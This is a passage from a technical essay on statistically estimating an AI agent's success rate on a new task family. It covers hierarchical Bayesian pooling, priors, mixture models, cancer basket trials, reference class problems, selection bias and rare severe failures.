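The left side is the log-odds of success, the scale that the Rasch model uses. μ is a baseline, xᵢ is a feature of the family, β is the effect of that feature, and uᵢ is how the family still differs after accounting for the feature. The standard deviation σ measures how much families differ and replaces K. Exchangeability now has to hold only among families with the same features.

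Suppose x is 1 for work that involves interpreting documents (Families D and E, and the disputes) and 0 for simple matching (A, B and C). The average log-odds are 2.89 for the matching families and 1.66 for the document families, so β is about −1.2. This lowers the starting estimate for disputes from 90% to 84%. But with only three matching families and two document families, the 95% interval for β runs from about −2.7 to +0.3, so the data are compatible with no effect. The organisation would be relying mostly on its own judgment that disputes resemble D and E.

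A family's expected difficulty can also go into the model as a known baseline. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* illustrates this with invented data on a cancer drug. In one tumour type, 6 of 29 patients (21%) respond to the drug, whereas 30% would respond to standard treatment. The model pools the log-odds ratio between the drug and standard treatment across tumour types, rather than the raw response rates, which differ for reasons unrelated to the drug. Pooling moves this tumour type's estimate up from −0.5 to zero, which means no difference. An organisation that knows how often its clerks get each kind of work right could likewise pool the agent's advantage or disadvantage relative to them.

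The logistic model can also handle nested data. If several disputes come from the same supplier, the model can add a supplier term with its own standard deviation, so that four disputes with one supplier count for less than four with different suppliers. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* uses three levels, with runs grouped by task and tasks grouped by scenario, where each scenario has its own tools and starting conditions. Each added level requires estimating another standard deviation, and 12 disputes from 12 different suppliers provide no information about how similar disputes from the same supplier are.

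These models have no simple formula for the posterior, so software draws thousands of plausible combinations of the unknowns. The share of draws with a dispute rate below 90% estimates the chance that the rate is below 90%.

### Why a fixed prior understates uncertainty

Beta(18, 2) treats both the 90% average and the K of 20 as known facts, although they come from only five families.

If K stays at 20 and the true average across all such families is at first equally likely to be 85%, 90% or 95%, the results from Families A to E change those chances to 24%, 69% and 7%. Before the first dispute, averaging over the three possibilities raises the chance that the dispute rate is below 80% from 8% to 12%. After 12 successes, it raises the chance that the rate is below 90% from 17% to 19%, so the fixed prior was only slightly too confident in this case.

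K is harder to estimate. The next table compares four values of K, with the average held at 90%. "Fit" is the probability of the results in Families A to E under each K, relative to their probability when K is 20.

| K | Standard deviation of family rates | Fit | Chance of a rate below 80%, before any disputes | Chance of a rate below 90%, after 12 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 points | 0.44 | 13% | 11% |
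| 20 | 6.5 points | 1.00 | 8% | 17% |
| 40 | 4.7 points | 0.92 | 3% | 24% |
| 80 | 3.3 points | 0.28 | 0.6% | 30% |

A K of 40 fits the old families almost as well as a K of 20. A full hierarchical model multiplies each fit by the prior probability of that K and averages the results. Because the fits are similar, the prior strongly influences the average.

The cautious choice of K depends on when the organisation decides. If families differ widely (a small K), the agent is more likely to do badly on a new one, but its own perfect record there also counts for more. A small K is therefore the more cautious assumption before the first dispute, while a large K is more cautious after 12 successes.

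### Choosing the prior on between-family spread

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, examined how much this prior matters when there are few groups. He used data from eight schools that had tested coaching programmes for the SAT, and estimated the standard deviation of the programmes' true effects in SAT points.

A uniform prior on that standard deviation worked well. Most of the posterior lay below 20 points, and the prior did not seem to constrain it. An *inverse-gamma* prior on the variance, with parameters as small as 0.001, had a sharp peak near zero, although many statisticians had been using it because they believed it was close to no prior at all. The peak pulled the posterior toward zero, so the model shrank the schools' estimates toward each other more than the data justified.

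The reason is that results from a few groups can never rule out a spread of zero. If the prior puts enough weight there, the posterior will too. The back-office agent is fairly safe from this, because 200 tasks per family leave little doubt that the families differ. Their results are about 500,000 times as likely with a K of 20 as they would be if all five families had the same 90% rate. This would be a real danger with only 12 tasks in each old family.

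Gelman then repeated the analysis with only three of the schools. The uniform prior now had the opposite problem, allowing implausibly large standard deviations and therefore too little shrinkage. (With one or two groups, a uniform prior produces no shrinkage.) He replaced it with a *half-Cauchy* prior with a scale of 25 points, which is highest at zero and falls off slowly. That removed most of the implausible values and left the rest of the posterior much as it was.

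Gelman advised starting with a uniform prior on the standard deviation when there are at least about five groups, and using the half-Cauchy or another half-t prior when there are fewer. Five families are on the borderline, and he worried about overestimating the spread with four or five. A later simulation study, *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), found that half-t priors usually gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation than inverse-gamma priors, but longer intervals.

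By 2018, Gelman had changed his preference again, writing in a blog post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, that he now favoured a half-normal prior with a scale of 1. This is a sensible choice for the agent's logistic model. The standard deviation of the five families' log-odds is about 0.75 after subtracting chance variation, and the prior easily allows that while making values above 3 very unlikely. The organisation should still try two or three priors and report whether its decision changes.

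### Protecting against a family that does not belong

A prior on the spread does not help much if disputes are unlike the other families. In 2016, Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed a mixture model for clinical trials that allows for this. Each group is either *exchangeable*, with a rate drawn from the common distribution, or *non-exchangeable*, with a broad prior of its own. The statistician chooses a starting probability that the group is exchangeable, and the group's results update it.

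The full method estimates the common distribution from all the groups. To illustrate the mechanism with a smaller version that uses fixed numbers, suppose the organisation gives an 80% chance that disputes belong with the old families, in which case the prior for the agent's success rate is Beta(18, 2), and a 20% chance that they don't, in which case it is the flat Beta(1, 1). The agent then succeeds on only 7 of 12 disputes.

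1. **Update each prior separately.** The pooled prior gives an estimate of 25/32, or 78%, and the flat prior gives 8/14, or 57%.
2. **Ask how well each prior predicted the record.** Under Beta(18, 2), the probability of exactly 7 successes in 12 was 1.5%. Under the flat prior it was 7.7%, because all 13 possible counts were equally likely.
3. **Reweight.** Multiplying by the starting chances gives 0.8 × 1.5% = 1.2% and 0.2 × 7.7% = 1.5%. The chance that disputes belong with the old families falls from 80% to 43%.
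4. **Average the two estimates.** 0.43 × 78% + 0.57 × 57% is about 66%.

| Successes in 12 disputes | Chance that disputes belong with the old families | Estimate from Beta(18, 2) alone | Estimate from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 95% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 9 | 82% | 84.4% | 82.1% |
| 7 | 43% | 78.1% | 66.2% |
| 6 | 21% | 75.0% | 55.2% |

An agent with a true success rate of 60% would typically succeed on about 7 of 12 disputes. With that record, ordinary shrinkage would overestimate its reliability by 18 percentage points, and the mixture by 6. When the agent's success rate on the new tasks is similar to its rate on the old families, the two methods give almost the same estimate.

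However, it reacts slowly to a moderately bad record. Nine successes in 12 slightly raise the chance that disputes belong, from 80% to 82%, because the flat prior gives that result a lower probability than the pooled prior does. The flat prior spreads probability over every possible rate, including rates near zero. Replacing it with a broad prior centred on a plausible rate for a hard family, such as 70%, would make the model react sooner.

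The starting probability is a judgment, so the organisation should check how much its conclusion depends on it. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* (Best, Price and colleagues, 2021) describes a *tipping-point analysis* for a similar mixture, which finds how much prior weight the related evidence needs before a conclusion holds. For the disputes, the conclusion could be that the agent's true rate exceeds 80%, with 95% confidence. The last column of the next table gives the chance that an agent with a true rate of only 70% would reach that standard with an unbroken run.

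| Starting chance that disputes belong | Disputes needed, all successful | Chance that a 70% agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 34% |
| 80% | 5 | 17% |
| 50% | 8 | 6% |
| 0% | 13 | 1% |

Accepting the agent after three successes requires a starting chance of at least 98% that disputes belong with the old families. Few organisations could justify that for a kind of work they have just begun. After the 12 successes actually recorded, a starting chance of about 2.5% is enough, so the conclusion hardly depends on which starting chance is chosen. Checks on the family's boundaries can inform that choice, but the 12 disputes alone provide little evidence for it.

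### Evidence from cancer trials

Cancer researchers have debated pooling for years in *basket trials*, which give one drug to patients who have different cancers but share a mutation. Each type of cancer may have only a few patients. Berry and colleagues argued in 2013 that a hierarchical model could make such trials more efficient by using results from one cancer to inform the estimates for the others.

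The review *Basket trials in oncology* explains that the model assumes the response rates in all the cancers come from a single bell-shaped distribution. This assumption is often wrong. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) cites the MyPathway study, in which the response to a pair of drugs differed greatly between tumour types with the same HER2 abnormality. In such cases, a plain hierarchical model pulls the estimates for unresponsive cancers up toward the average, and the trial can wrongly conclude that the drug works in them. The equivalent mistake for an agent is approving it for a task family it is bad at, as in the 34% figure above.

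Supporters of hierarchical models had hoped that the data would prevent this. If the groups' results looked different, the model would estimate a large spread and borrow little. Freidlin and Korn (2013), in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*, tested the idea by simulation and found that it did not work well because the outcomes contained too little information to determine whether borrowing was appropriate. They thought simple pooling could still be useful when researchers had strong reasons to expect a similar effect in every group.

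If each of the five old families had only 12 tasks, the organisation could not tell whether the agent's reliability really differed between them. Chance alone would give the observed rates a standard deviation of 8.5 points, and the real differences between families would raise this only to about 10.8 points. That increase is too small to detect, because a standard deviation estimated from five groups is typically off by about a third.

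The back-office agent has 200 tasks in each old family, which is much better data than most basket trials have and enough to show that its families differ. But data from the old families cannot show whether disputes belong with them. The organisation can judge that only from the 12 disputes and what it knows about the work, so Freidlin and Korn's criticism applies in full.

One alternative is "pruning and pooling", which nine of the 41 methods in *Basket trials in oncology* use. The trial drops the cancers that respond badly at an interim check, then combines the results for the rest. This would predict an agent's success on new work poorly, because it would discard results like Family E's.

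### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

AI evaluators have begun to use hierarchical Bayesian models, mainly for benchmarks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package from the UK's AI Security Institute and demonstrates it on three sets of results.

In one evaluation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated its success rate at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and put the overall rate midway between the two. Pooling all the questions would have given about 78%, because there were more reasoning questions.

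The most relevant demonstration for agents used GAIA's 165 tasks. Four models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, attempted them about ten times each at various levels of reasoning effort, producing 11,650 results. On most tasks, the agents either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate, fitted these results better than a binomial model without that variation, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for agent evaluations.

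The package's example priors need care, though. For the coding and reasoning data, Luettgau and colleagues gave the standard deviation between domains a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 on the log-odds scale. With thousands of questions per domain, this hardly affected the two estimates. For the back-office agent, whose families have a standard deviation of about 0.75, the same prior would pull that estimate down to roughly 0.25. This is equivalent to a K of about 180 and would give the 12 disputes a weight of 0.06 instead of 0.375, so the 0.1 scale is the first thing to change when copying the example.

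Their rule for declaring two success rates equivalent is also risky with short records. It treats two models as equivalent if the narrower 95% interval lies entirely inside the wider one, and a short record produces a wide interval that will contain many narrower ones. With a flat prior, the interval for disputes runs from 79% to 100%, and Family C's runs from about 90% to 97%. Under the rule, the agent would count as equally good at both, even though the dispute record is also compatible with a rate of 80%.

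*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), by the developers of HiBayES, compares their approach with simpler ones. One of these is the *cluster bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws whole groups of results at random, with replacement, and measures uncertainty by how much the estimate varies between draws. On question-and-answer benchmarks, the hierarchical models gave less biased estimates. On an agent benchmark, their estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's.

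That is useful evidence, but a strong prior makes even a wrong estimate stable. The developers also have a stake in the result.

Some people prefer the bootstrap because it needs no priors. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a version for agents that operate computer applications. Within each application, it resamples the scenarios, then the configurations within each scenario, then the repeat runs. This captures variation that resampling only the runs would miss. But the method fails when the record is perfect. Resampling 12 successes always gives 12 successes, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

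NIST recommends the *generalized linear mixed model*, a close relative of the logistic model, and tested it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It gave similar estimates of success on the wider population of questions to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, which the method offers some ways to check.

NIST's statistical model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, compares two tasks on which a set of AI models averaged about 83%. One was solving word problems about simple tables, and the other was judging whether logical arguments were valid. When a question was repeated, the models were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but their success varied more between table questions. New tasks are therefore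 more useful for evaluating work like the table questions, and repeat runs are more useful for work like the logic questions.

NIST also found that question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. If an organisation adds a difficulty feature to its statistical model based on what its clerks find hard, it should check that feature against the agent's results in the old task families before using it to predict results in the new one.

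## How wrongly defined task families mislead, and how to detect it

The estimates for contract disputes depend on which tasks the organisation has grouped together. Suppose a supplier contests a late-delivery charge under an amended contract. The agent has succeeded at 90% of its tasks overall and 83.5% of those that involve interpreting documents (Families D and E), and it has not yet failed at a contract dispute. The new task belongs to all three groups, and the data alone do not determine which rate applies to it. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Choosing the narrowest group does not solve it, because the narrowest possible group contains only the task itself.

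Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every main interpretation of probability has a version of the reference class problem, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief. People usually associate the problem with defining probability as a long-run frequency, but a Bayesian model doesn't avoid it, because someone still has to decide what counts as a family and which families to pool.

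*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) explains why an organisation that sets a rule for hundreds of disputes is better placed than someone predicting a single one. Suppose two groupings give predictions more than 10 points apart on a large share of tasks, and consider those of these tasks for which the first grouping predicts the higher rate. The agent's actual success rate on them must be more than 5 points away from at least one of the two average predictions. With enough results from these tasks, the organisation can find out which prediction is wrong for them and correct it.

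Roth and Tolbert repeat this step until the two sets of predictions nearly agree. In their example, getting them within 5 points of each other on 95% of cases takes up to about 34,000 results. A short record can settle only large disagreements. The 12 successes favour a rate of 90% over one of 83.5% by 2.5 to 1, and telling those two rates apart reliably would take about 150 disputes. Six successes in a row are enough to rule out a rate of 60%, because an agent with that rate would achieve them less than 5% of the time.

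### Families that are too broad

Suppose the agent succeeds on 98% of routine disputes, where both sides read the contract the same way, and on 60% of contested ones, where they read it differently. A clerk can tell the two apart from the supplier's first message. If 90% of disputes are routine, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60%, or 94.2%, close to the credibility formula's 93.75%. If the mix later becomes 60% routine and 40% contested, the success rate falls to 82.8% and failures nearly triple, even though the agent hasn't changed.

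The drop equals the change in the share of contested disputes multiplied by the gap between the two rates, here 0.3 × 38 points, or 11.4 points. The old rate is too high if hard tasks become more common and too low if they become rarer. If an organisation starts an agent on its simplest disputes, the old rate will probably be too high.

A change in the mix can also make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose a new configuration succeeds on 99% of routine disputes and 65% of contested ones, but starts work after the mix has shifted. Its overall rate is 85.4%, below the old configuration's 94.2%, even though it is better at both kinds. This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a comparison that holds in every subgroup reverses in the combined data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* gives a medical example in which treated patients recover more often than untreated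 patients overall, but less often among men and among women considered separately.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a vision system for driving that detected 65% of the people in its test images, a figure based on 24,650 cases. It did equally well on clear days. In fog at dawn or dusk, it detected only 5 of 22 people, from which their method estimated a rate of 25%. The foggy cases were too few to affect the overall figure, but a car that often drove in fog would miss far more people than that figure implies.

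The remedy is to estimate a success rate for each kind of task and weight the rates by the mix the organisation expects. If wⱼ is the expected share of kind j, pⱼ its success rate and nⱼ the number of its tasks in the record, the estimate is Σ wⱼpⱼ and its variance is Σ wⱼ²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/nⱼ. Suppose the record has 54 routine disputes and 6 contested ones, and the organisation expects a 60/40 mix. The standard error is 8.1 points, and 98% of the variance comes from the six contested disputes. Ten more contested disputes would cut the standard error to about 5 points, while ten more routine ones would leave it at 8.1.

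### Families grouped by surface likeness

Tasks can share an obvious feature without sharing whatever determines whether an agent succeeds at them. A well-documented example of this kind of mismatch comes from a cancer trial. The drug vemurafenib blocks a protein altered by BRAF V600 mutations, and about half of melanoma patients with such a mutation respond to it. Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues (2015), in *Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations*, gave it to patients who had the same mutation but other cancers.

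| Cancer | Patients assessed | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdheim–Chester disease or Langerhans' cell histiocytosis | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| Non-small-cell lung | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| Anaplastic thyroid | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Bile duct | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Colorectal | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All five | 58 | 17 | 29% |

The pooled 29% is too low for lung cancer and much too high for colorectal cancer. Laboratory work suggested that colorectal tumours resist the drug by activating another growth signal, EGFR. Hyman and colleagues therefore added cetuximab, which blocks EGFR, for a further group of colorectal patients. Only 1 of 26 responded, although about half had some tumour shrinkage that was too small to count as a response.

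With groups this small, chance could explain part of the pattern. But the review *BRAFV600E-mutant metastatic NSCLC* lists three more studies of single BRAF-blocking drugs in colorectal cancer that also found few responses, with rates of 5% among 21 patients, 11% among 9 and 0% among 18. The mutation was still a useful guide in other cancers. The systematic review *BRAF-targeted therapy in non-melanomatous BRAF-mutant tumours* describes early trial data showing responses in more than 20 types of tumour that carry it.

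Pooling hides such a difference. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the vemurafenib results in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*. A plain hierarchical model raised the estimated colorectal response rate from 1% to 10%. It also raised the chance that the rate exceeded 15%, the level the trial treated as inactive, from 1% to 26%. They also tried the mixture model that allows a group not to belong with the others, giving every cancer a 50% chance of belonging at the start. Afterwards, colorectal cancer, the most different of the five, was still at 50%, while the chances for the other four had fallen.

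Daniells and colleagues then simulated trials with 13 patients in each of five groups. They set the approval threshold so that a drug that worked in no group would pass in 10% of cases. When the drug worked in two, three or four of the groups, using the plain hierarchical model led to wrongly approving it in the remaining groups between 22% and 42% of the time.

For the back-office agent, the surface feature might be the file type. A price query and a contested delivery charge may both arrive as an email with a contract and an invoice attached. The price query requires the agent to find a number, while the contested charge requires it to decide whether a strike excuses a late delivery. The agent's reliability may differ between the two because, according to Princeton's summary of its agent tests, an agent that is reliable at open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service,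 or vice versa. Before pooling results, the organisation should write down why it expects a shared feature to affect success, then split the old results by a competing feature, as Hyman and colleagues did by tissue.

### Boundaries drawn after seeing the results

Suppose the agent has now handled 60 disputes and succeeded on 54. A manager notices that four of the six failures involved amended contracts, and that only ten of the 60 contracts had amendments. Splitting the family into disputes with and without amendments gives 6 successes in 10 (60%) with them and 48 in 50 (96%) without.

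If the six failures had landed at random among the 60 disputes, the chance of four or more in a given group of ten would be:

Σ C(6, k) · C(54, 10 − k) / C(60, 10), for k = 4, 5 and 6

This gives the split a one-sided p-value of about 0.005, which is strong evidence only if the manager chose the split in advance. If the manager had tried 20 independent splits, by supplier, month, amount and so on, the chance of finding at least one this extreme would be 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%.

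When such a split arises by chance, both new estimates are wrong. If the agent's true rate were 90% everywhere, for example, the 96% would be too high and the 60% far too low. The overestimate is more dangerous, because the organisation is likely to give the agent more freedom in the family that seems safe.

The organisation can run a fairer test on the log by shuffling the six failures among the 60 disputes at random, searching all 20 splits for the most extreme one, and repeating this a few thousand times. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a split at least as extreme as the real one. Unlike the simple formula, this test also works when the splits overlap, as they usually do.

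New tasks provide stronger evidence. If the agent's true success rate on amended contracts were 90%, it would fail four or more of the next ten only about 1% of the time. Until those results arrive, the manager can treat amendments as a suspected problem and keep checking the disputes that involve them.

The vemurafenib trial had a good rule for adding groups. Hyman and colleagues named six cancers in advance and put all others in a seventh group. During the trial they created two more groups because enough patients with those diseases had enrolled, a reason that did not depend on how anyone responded. An organisation could likewise decide now that any type of claim will get its own estimate once it reaches 30 tasks. Even with such a rule, looking at many groups raises the risk of false findings. Hyman and colleagues did not correct for this and warned that some of their positive findings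 could be false.

### Selected and rescued records

Suppose 60 of every 100 disputes are routine and 40 are contested, and a clerk forwards all the routine ones to the agent but only ten of the contested ones. The agent succeeds on about 65 of the 70 it receives, or 93%, but it would succeed on only 82.8% of the full workload. Selection usually inflates the record because people hand over the work they expect to go well. It can also deflate the record if staff settle the easy disputes themselves and forward the rest.

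Weighting by the expected mix corrects the estimate if the log records the feature the clerk used to choose which disputes to forward. It fails if the clerk relied on an unrecorded impression, because the routine disputes the clerk forwarded may then be easier than the routine ones the clerk kept. To check, the organisation can give the agent a random sample of the disputes the clerk would have kept, withhold its drafts from the suppliers, and compare the success rates.

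Quiet help from colleagues also inflates a record. A person who fixes a share r of the agent's failures before anyone grades them has the same effect on the record as a grader who passes that share of wrong outcomes. The same correction therefore turns the recorded rate g into the true rate p:

p = (g − r) / (1 − r)

If people fixed half of the agent's failures, a recorded success rate of 90% corresponds to a true rate of 80%. For the 12 disputes, the same assumption would lower the 95% lower bound from 78% to 56%. The old families may need correcting too. If staff had fixed a fifth of the agent's failures there, the true average would be 87.5%, not 90%.

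Grading the agent's draft before any correction, as the dispute record requires, prevents part of this error, but the draft may already reflect human help. A colleague may have attached a missing delivery note, reworded the request or answered a question the agent asked halfway through. The agent won't have this help once it works alone, so the log needs a column for any human contribution before the draft.

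Herd and colleagues describe *shadow mode*, in which a system processes real inputs but its outputs have no effect on safety. The back-office agent could work this way, without help, on disputes that staff are settling themselves. The difference between its success rates in supervised work and in shadow mode estimates how much the help improved its results. Small differences are hard to measure. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 tasks in each mode.

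### Checks that need no outcomes

One way to check a family's definition before the agent attempts any new tasks is to compare the features of incoming tasks with those in the record. Suppose 40% of incoming disputes are contested, but none of the 12 in the record was. Twelve disputes drawn at random from the incoming ones would all be uncontested only 0.2% of the time, so either the workload has changed or someone selected the record. If only 10% of incoming disputes were contested, this would happen 28% of the time. The absence of contested disputes would then be no sign of selection, but the record would still contain no evidence about how the agent handles them.

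Another check is to have two people classify the same tasks separately, without seeing the results. Their raw agreement rate can mislead when one category is common. Suppose they agree on 90% of disputes, and each calls 80% of them routine. Two people applying the labels at random at those rates would agree 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, here (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The disputes on which they disagree show where the definition needs rewriting.

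Mislabelling distorts the estimates for small groups most. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-day cases into other conditions to imitate labelling errors. The detector's estimated success rate rose moderately for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, but for the small group with fog at dawn or dusk it rose visibly even with few errors. Moving just 1% of the 4,242 clear-day cases into the foggy group would raise its estimate from 25% to about 51%. Similarly, a few routine disputes mislabelled as contested could hide how badly the agent does on contested ones.

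### Checks that use outcomes

Leaving out each old family and predicting it from the others gave an average miss of 6.5 points. The same exercise can test whether a miss is larger than the model allows. Without Family E, the collective mean is 92.75% and K is about 61. A beta-binomial model with those values gives only a 0.3% chance of a result as low as Family E's 158 successes in 200. Either Family E doesn't belong with the others, or four families had led the organisation to underestimate how much families differ. The results cannot distinguish these explanations, but both are reasons for caution about a sixth family. (The 0.3% treats the mean and K as exact, so it somewhat exaggerates the surprise.)

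Daniells and colleagues use a similar idea in a rule that excludes a group from pooling if its observed rate differs from every other group's by more than a set cut-off. With equal groups of 13 patients and the strictest cut-off, the rule kept the rate of false approvals at 11% or less across their main scenarios. A cut-off of 5 points would exclude only Family E, whose rate is 9 points below the next closest. The rule is less useful when groups differ in size, because their observed rates rarely match and the strictest cut-off then excludes almost every group. Family E should stay in the estimate anyway, so the rule is better used as a warning.

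Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, left out whole kinds of task when testing a method that forecasts how much text, in tokens, an agent will process. On an unfamiliar kind, the method's errors were 1.31 times those of the agent's own forecasts at the start of a model call, and 1.47 times for the rest of the task. Adapting the method with 20 tasks of the new kind lowered these ratios to 0.82 and 0.85. The test measured forecasts of token use rather than of success, but the result supports testing a forecast on a task family that played no part in building it.

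Comparing scatter with the binomial distribution tests whether one success rate fits several groups. If group j has nⱼ tasks and sⱼ successes, and the overall success rate is p̂, calculate:

X² = Σ (sⱼ − nⱼp̂)² / [nⱼp̂(1 − p̂)]

If all J groups share one rate, X² averages about J − 1 and follows a chi-squared distribution. For Families A to E, X² is 43 instead of about 4, so their rates clearly differ. Within a family, the groups could be suppliers, months or types of claim.

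The test often misses real differences in small records. For the five cancers in the vemurafenib table, X² is about 8 and the p-value about 0.09, so the test would not have rejected a common response rate at the usual 5% threshold. A p-value above the threshold therefore does not justify pooling.

The test also needs groups that differ in their mix of tasks. If each dispute has a 90% chance of being routine and a 10% chance of being contested, the total number of successes follows the same binomial distribution as if every dispute had a 94.2% chance of success, so no test of the total can reveal the two kinds. The organisation needs a logged feature that separates them, or repeat runs showing that some disputes fail much more consistently than others.

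A *posterior predictive check* can test other aspects of the model:

1. Draw a plausible set of success rates from the fitted model.
2. Use them to simulate a record of the same size as the real one.
3. Calculate a figure that matters to the decision, such as the lowest success rate in any family.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and see how often the simulated figure is as extreme as the real one.

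If every family had a 90% success rate, a simulated record would almost never include a family as low as 79%. With family rates drawn from Beta(18, 2), about a third of simulated records do, so this model can reproduce Family E's result. This is a lenient test, because Family E helped determine the model's parameters. A stricter test uses a figure the model was not fitted to, such as the difference between amended and unamended contracts or the longest run of failures.

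The final check is to repeat the estimate under different definitions. The organisation might group disputes with all five old families or only with the document families, D and E. If it uses only D and E, it might keep K at 20 or re-estimate K from those two families, which gives about 40.

| Disputes grouped with | K | Estimate after 12 of 12 | Chance that the true rate is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
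| Families A to E | 20 | 93.8% | 17% |
| Families D and E | 20 | 89.7% | 46% |
| Families D and E | 40 | 87.3% | 70% |

The highest and lowest estimates are 6.5 percentage points apart, which means between about 6 and 13 expected failures in the next 100 disputes. The estimate in the last row is unreliable because two families are hardly enough to estimate K. But all three definitions are defensible, so reporting only the first row would hide the main uncertainty. If the organisation requires a 90% success rate, its decision depends on a judgment about which other tasks disputes resemble, and whoever makes that decision should see all three rows.

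### When the record holds no task of the troublesome kind

If no contested dispute has reached the agent, its 12 successes can pass every check that uses outcomes. Those checks compare parts of the record with each other or with a model fitted to it, so they provide no information about tasks missing from the record. Comparing features may reveal the gap, but only if someone thought to log the relevant feature. Herd and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, whose overall estimate weights each situation by how often it has occurred and so gives no weight to one that nobody has met or imagined. In their test set, a truck on a foggy night appeared only once, and the detector missed it.

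Suppose the estimate of 93.75% is right for the kinds of dispute in the record, but a kind missing from the record makes up a share s of the future workload. The agent's success rate on the missing kind could be anything from 0 to 100%, so its overall rate could be anywhere from (1 − s) × 93.75% to (1 − s) × 93.75% + s. If s is 10%, the range is 84.4% to 94.4%. The record puts only a weak limit on s. A kind that is absent from 12 randomly chosen disputes could still make up 22% of the workload, at 95% confidence, which would lower the bottom of the range to about 73%. If a clerk chose the disputes instead, the record puts no limit on s.

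Only evidence from outside the record can narrow that range. Staff who handled contract disputes before the agent did can list the kinds that went badly or took longest. The organisation can then run the agent on closed disputes of those kinds, with the eventual settlement hidden, or write test cases where no old ones exist. The results show whether the agent can do the work, but the organisation has to use its own correspondence to estimate how often such disputes will arrive. If it can't get such evidence, it can narrow the inclusion rule to the kinds of dispute already in the record and leave the others with staff.

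## Allowing for rare and severe failures

Some failures are so rare that even a representative record of a well-defined task family may contain none of them. The estimated success rate of 93.75% on contract disputes also gives the same weight to a muddled reply that a clerk has to rewrite and a large payment that the company can't recover.

A *severe* failure is one where the agent's draft would have caused serious, irreversible harm if nobody had stopped it. Suppose the log contains no severe failures, either in the 12 disputes or among the 100 failures in Families A to E.

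The earlier methods give no usable estimate from such a record. In the credibility formula, the within-family and between-family variances are both zero, so K is 0/0. A hierarchical model will produce an estimate, but it comes mostly from the prior.

Pooling can also make severe failures look too unlikely, because the old families offered few chances for one. A badly matched invoice rarely commits the company to anything, whereas conceding a contract claim can. With no severe cases among 100 failures, the rule of three suggests that at most 3% of failures are severe. Multiplying that by a 6.25% failure rate gives at most about 0.2% of disputes, or one in 500, but the old families' clean record is weak evidence about disputes.

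A smooth prior can determine the answer without anyone noticing. Suppose the organisation is 90% sure that the severe-failure rate on disputes is below 1 in 1,000. A Beta(1, 2301) prior matches that belief and, after the 12 disputes, gives less than a one-in-ten-billion chance that the rate is above 1%. But the organisation never said how the other 10% of its belief was spread. If all of it were on rates just above 1%, the chance would be 9%, and 12 disputes are too few to show which figure is right.

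### How much failure-free evidence a claim takes

Self-driving cars raised this problem earlier and on a larger scale. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure and C is the required confidence, the number of failure-free miles is:

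n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the exact version of the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the best case because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock found that to estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

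Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure. At the 2013 national rate, that distance would involve about three deaths, and a driver of average safety would have a 5% chance of covering it without a death. But Waymo's published table groups deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether there were any deaths.

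The mileage does provide good evidence about more common crashes. Waymo's figures imply about 183 crashes with any injury, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers, and about 3 with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58. Chance can't explain gaps that large. The comparison covers ordinary streets in Waymo's own areas, and the human benchmark excludes freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also note that the cars are restricted to pre-mapped urban roads.

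Dividing a track record into smaller groups quickly leaves little evidence in each. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for the Atlanta area, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

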